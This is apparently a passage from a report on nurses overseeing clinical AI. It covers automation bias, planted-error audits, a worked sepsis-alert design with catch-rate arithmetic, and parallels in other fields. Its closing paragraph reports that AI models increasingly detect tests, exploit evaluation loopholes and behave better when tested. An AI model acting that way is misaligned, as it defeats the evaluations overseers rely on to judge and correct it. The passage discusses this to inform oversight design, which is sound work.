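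Explanations can help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an output as it becomes harder to verify. A sepsis alert might therefore be more useful if it showed the last blood pressure reading, its time and a button to repeat the measurement, rather than a chart of how much each input contributed to the score. This would help a nurse spot an outdated or faulty reading, but not a model that combines correct readings badly.

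### Reviewers and planted errors

Nurses who work as dedicated reviewers, as Kaiser's remote nurses do, can have time that ward nurses lack. But time and expertise do not remove automation bias. In the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI's first ten suggestions to the 27 radiologists were correct, which established its credibility. When it later made mistakes, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. A reviewer who uses a usually accurate tool every day may come to trust it in the same way. Staffing one reviewer post around the clock also takes 168 hours a week, or about five nurses before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

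A hospital can directly measure how often nurses catch AI errors by planting some. Airports similarly use software to insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tell screeners whether they missed one. A hospital could invent a patient and put a mistake in that patient's AI-drafted summary, or send an alert about that patient, without putting a real patient at risk.

The hospital would need to plant many errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If nurses caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If they caught 70 of 100, the range would narrow to about 60% to 78%. The tests would also take nurses' time, and nurses who knew about them would probably be more careful than usual. There appears to be no published trial showing that planted errors improve nurses' checking of AI on wards.

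### Protecting overrides and suspending tools

Legal and contractual rights can reduce nurses' fear of being punished for an override, but a hospital also has to tell them whether their overrides were right. This feedback is not enough on its own, since participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues got it after every case and still accepted half of the wrong advice. Feedback may be more useful for fixing the software. Managers should also avoid rewarding low override rates because, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes, close agreement with a model can reflect over-reliance.

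Suspending a faulty tool protects every patient on the ward, not just the one whose nurse overrides it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers calling for rules on retiring tools, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do it. Suspending a tool also stops its correct warnings, so the ward needs another way to find the patients it would have correctly flagged. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends having a tested fallback before a tool goes into full use, and considering new tests whenever anyone changes the model, its instructions or its permissions.

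### A worked design for a sepsis alert

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A hospital has 180 patients across six wards, and each nurse cares for five. In a silent run, where staff don't see the alerts, the hospital found that its sepsis model would issue 240 alerts a month, or eight a day. Of these, 180 would be false and 60 correct, but 48 of the correct alerts would be for patients the team was already treating, leaving 12 useful ones.

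| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| Who sees the alert? | The bedside nurse and a rapid response nurse who has no patients of her own |
| What independent information do they have? | The bedside nurse examines the patient, while the rapid response nurse reads the chart |
| How long do they have? | Ten minutes for the check, starting within 15 minutes of the alert |
| Who settles a disagreement? | A physician at the bedside within 30 minutes, or the senior physician on call if nobody comes |
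| What may the alert trigger on its own? | Repeat vital signs and a blood test, but not fluids or antibiotics |

At first, the bedside nurse sees only a request to assess the patient. A colleague looks after her other four patients while she records skin colour, breathing, alertness, urine output, any catheters and the family's concerns. She then says whether she suspects sepsis, and the software saves her answer before it shows the score.

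If every request came from an alert, the nurse would know that the model had flagged the patient, so the software also sends two requests a day about patients who scored just below the threshold. Those checks may also find some patients the model missed.

If both nurses suspect sepsis, they call the physician. If neither does, they dismiss the alert and reassess the patient two hours later. If they disagree, the physician sees both original answers, and a charge nurse cannot order treatment in the meantime. A nurse who finds a patient in immediate danger skips these steps and calls the emergency team.

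The hospital logs the score, the software version, both nurses' answers, who settled any disagreement, what treatment followed and the time of each step. It also logs whether the colleague was available to cover. Every month, two clinicians review the charts of 120 randomly chosen alerts, mixed with some of the other requests. Without seeing the score or the nurses' answers, they decide whether each patient had sepsis. They include untreated patients so that a wrongly dismissed alert is not counted as a false alarm.

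The hospital decides when to withdraw the tool by comparing the harm the tool prevents with the harm it causes. Suppose nurses pass on 90% of useful alerts, and each useful alert they pass on has a 20% chance of preventing serious harm. Suppose also that treating a patient because of a false alert has a 4% chance of causing serious harm.

harm prevented = 12 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 2.16 patients a month

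harm caused = 180 × (1 − catch rate) × 0.04 = 7.2 × (1 − catch rate)

The tool's benefit and harm are equal when staff catch 70% of its false alerts, meaning that someone stops them before treatment. Below that rate, the tool does more harm than good. A random sample of 120 alerts would contain about 90 false ones. Staff would have to catch at least 71 of these, or 79%, to keep the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 70%, so the hospital withdraws the tool if they catch fewer.

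That limit depends on nurses passing on the useful alerts. If they passed on only 60%, the break-even catch rate would rise to 80%. A month's sample would contain only about six useful alerts, so the hospital would need to pool many months of reviews to measure the share that nurses pass on.

If a fault keeps recurring, the charge nurse should be able to suspend the tool on her ward for 24 hours without waiting for the monthly review. Nurses would use a simple hand-calculated score in the meantime. With 12 useful alerts a month across six wards, suspending the tool on one ward for a day would lose a useful alert about one time in 15.

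The design takes a lot of staff time. Bedside checks take about 50 hours a month and chart reviews another 60, which together come to more than nine hours for each useful alert. That excludes the time of the rapid response nurse, the physicians and the colleagues who cover.

### The case for relying less on the check

A hospital could make its nurses' catch rate matter less. By the same calculation, a better model that halved the number of false alerts would lower the break-even catch rate from 70% to 40%. Limiting what an alert may trigger could have a larger effect. If a false alert led only to a blood test and a second look, with a one in 1,000 chance of serious harm, all 180 false alerts would harm about 0.2 patients a month even if staff caught none. The useful alerts would still prevent harm to about two patients a month, provided a physician then treated those patients promptly.

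There is also evidence that human review can make an accurate system worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the score of physicians who worked with it. Language models have improved considerably since both trials.

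An independent safeguard can also stop errors that nurses miss. On infusion pumps, hard limits led to more corrections than alerts that nurses could override. A second AI system could check the first, but only if it reaches its own conclusion. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. Even so, when it was given that answer, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it wasn't. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates a similar risk in software security, where a language model that looks for flaws in code may rely too much on another program's assurances.

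### What nurses know that the record does not

The trials in which AI matched or outperformed physicians all used written cases, for which somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and written down what mattered. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians have to gather this information themselves. On a ward, nurses do much of that work. For example, Adam Hart's patient had a dialysis catheter that the order for fluids did not account for. Slurred speech can also reveal a stroke before a chest sensor detects anything.

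This is a strong reason to keep nurses in the process, but not to ask them to approve every output. A nurse is well placed to say that a patient is grey, confused or unusually quiet, but much less able to judge whether a model has weighed 80 laboratory values correctly. A hospital could therefore ask her what she can see that the record does not show, and let her answer stop treatment until a physician arrives. The surgeon would be better to ask about an AI summary of an operation.

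Patients and staff also want human review. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) convened a panel at Geneva University Hospitals that included clinicians, patients, caregivers and students. The panel's most critical transparency requirement was human review of automated decisions, chosen by 84%. Members also wanted more transparency from tools that recommend treatment than from tools that only provide information. The panel was small and self-selected, and its preferences do not show that human review works. They do fit with reserving the strictest checks for decisions that could do the most harm.

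### Other high-stakes uses

Testing how people work with AI when it makes errors is relevant well beyond hospitals. Morey, Rayo and Woods compare nursing with aviation and nuclear power, using imagined cases in which software misses a sudden downdraught or labels a fall in coolant pressure as harmless. They say their tests have shown the same pattern in several safety-critical fields, where people perform better with AI when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong.

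Criminal justice also shows why agreement is a poor measure of oversight. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software used in Catalonia to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. Most of the agreement may be about prisoners it correctly rates as low-risk, so the rate does not show whether officials catch its errors.

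Some parts of the sepsis design depend on features of nursing. A nurse can examine the patient, but an operator in a control room may see the plant only through instruments, and software that filters alarms can hide the evidence the operator needs to contradict it. Hospitals can usually find out within days whether a patient had sepsis. A prisoner whose high score keeps them locked up has no chance to prove it wrong, so a court or prison could not calculate a catch rate the same way. A ward can also return to hand-calculated scores for a day, while a pilot about to land has no time for a second opinion. In hospitals, physicians have authority over treatment, although junior staff in other fields also have to contradict their superiors.

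Pre-launch tests may be less reliable for general-purpose AI than for a sepsis score. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A sepsis score does the same calculation in a test as on the ward. An AI agent may behave better when it detects a test, so its overseers would need to rely more on checks of randomly chosen real work.
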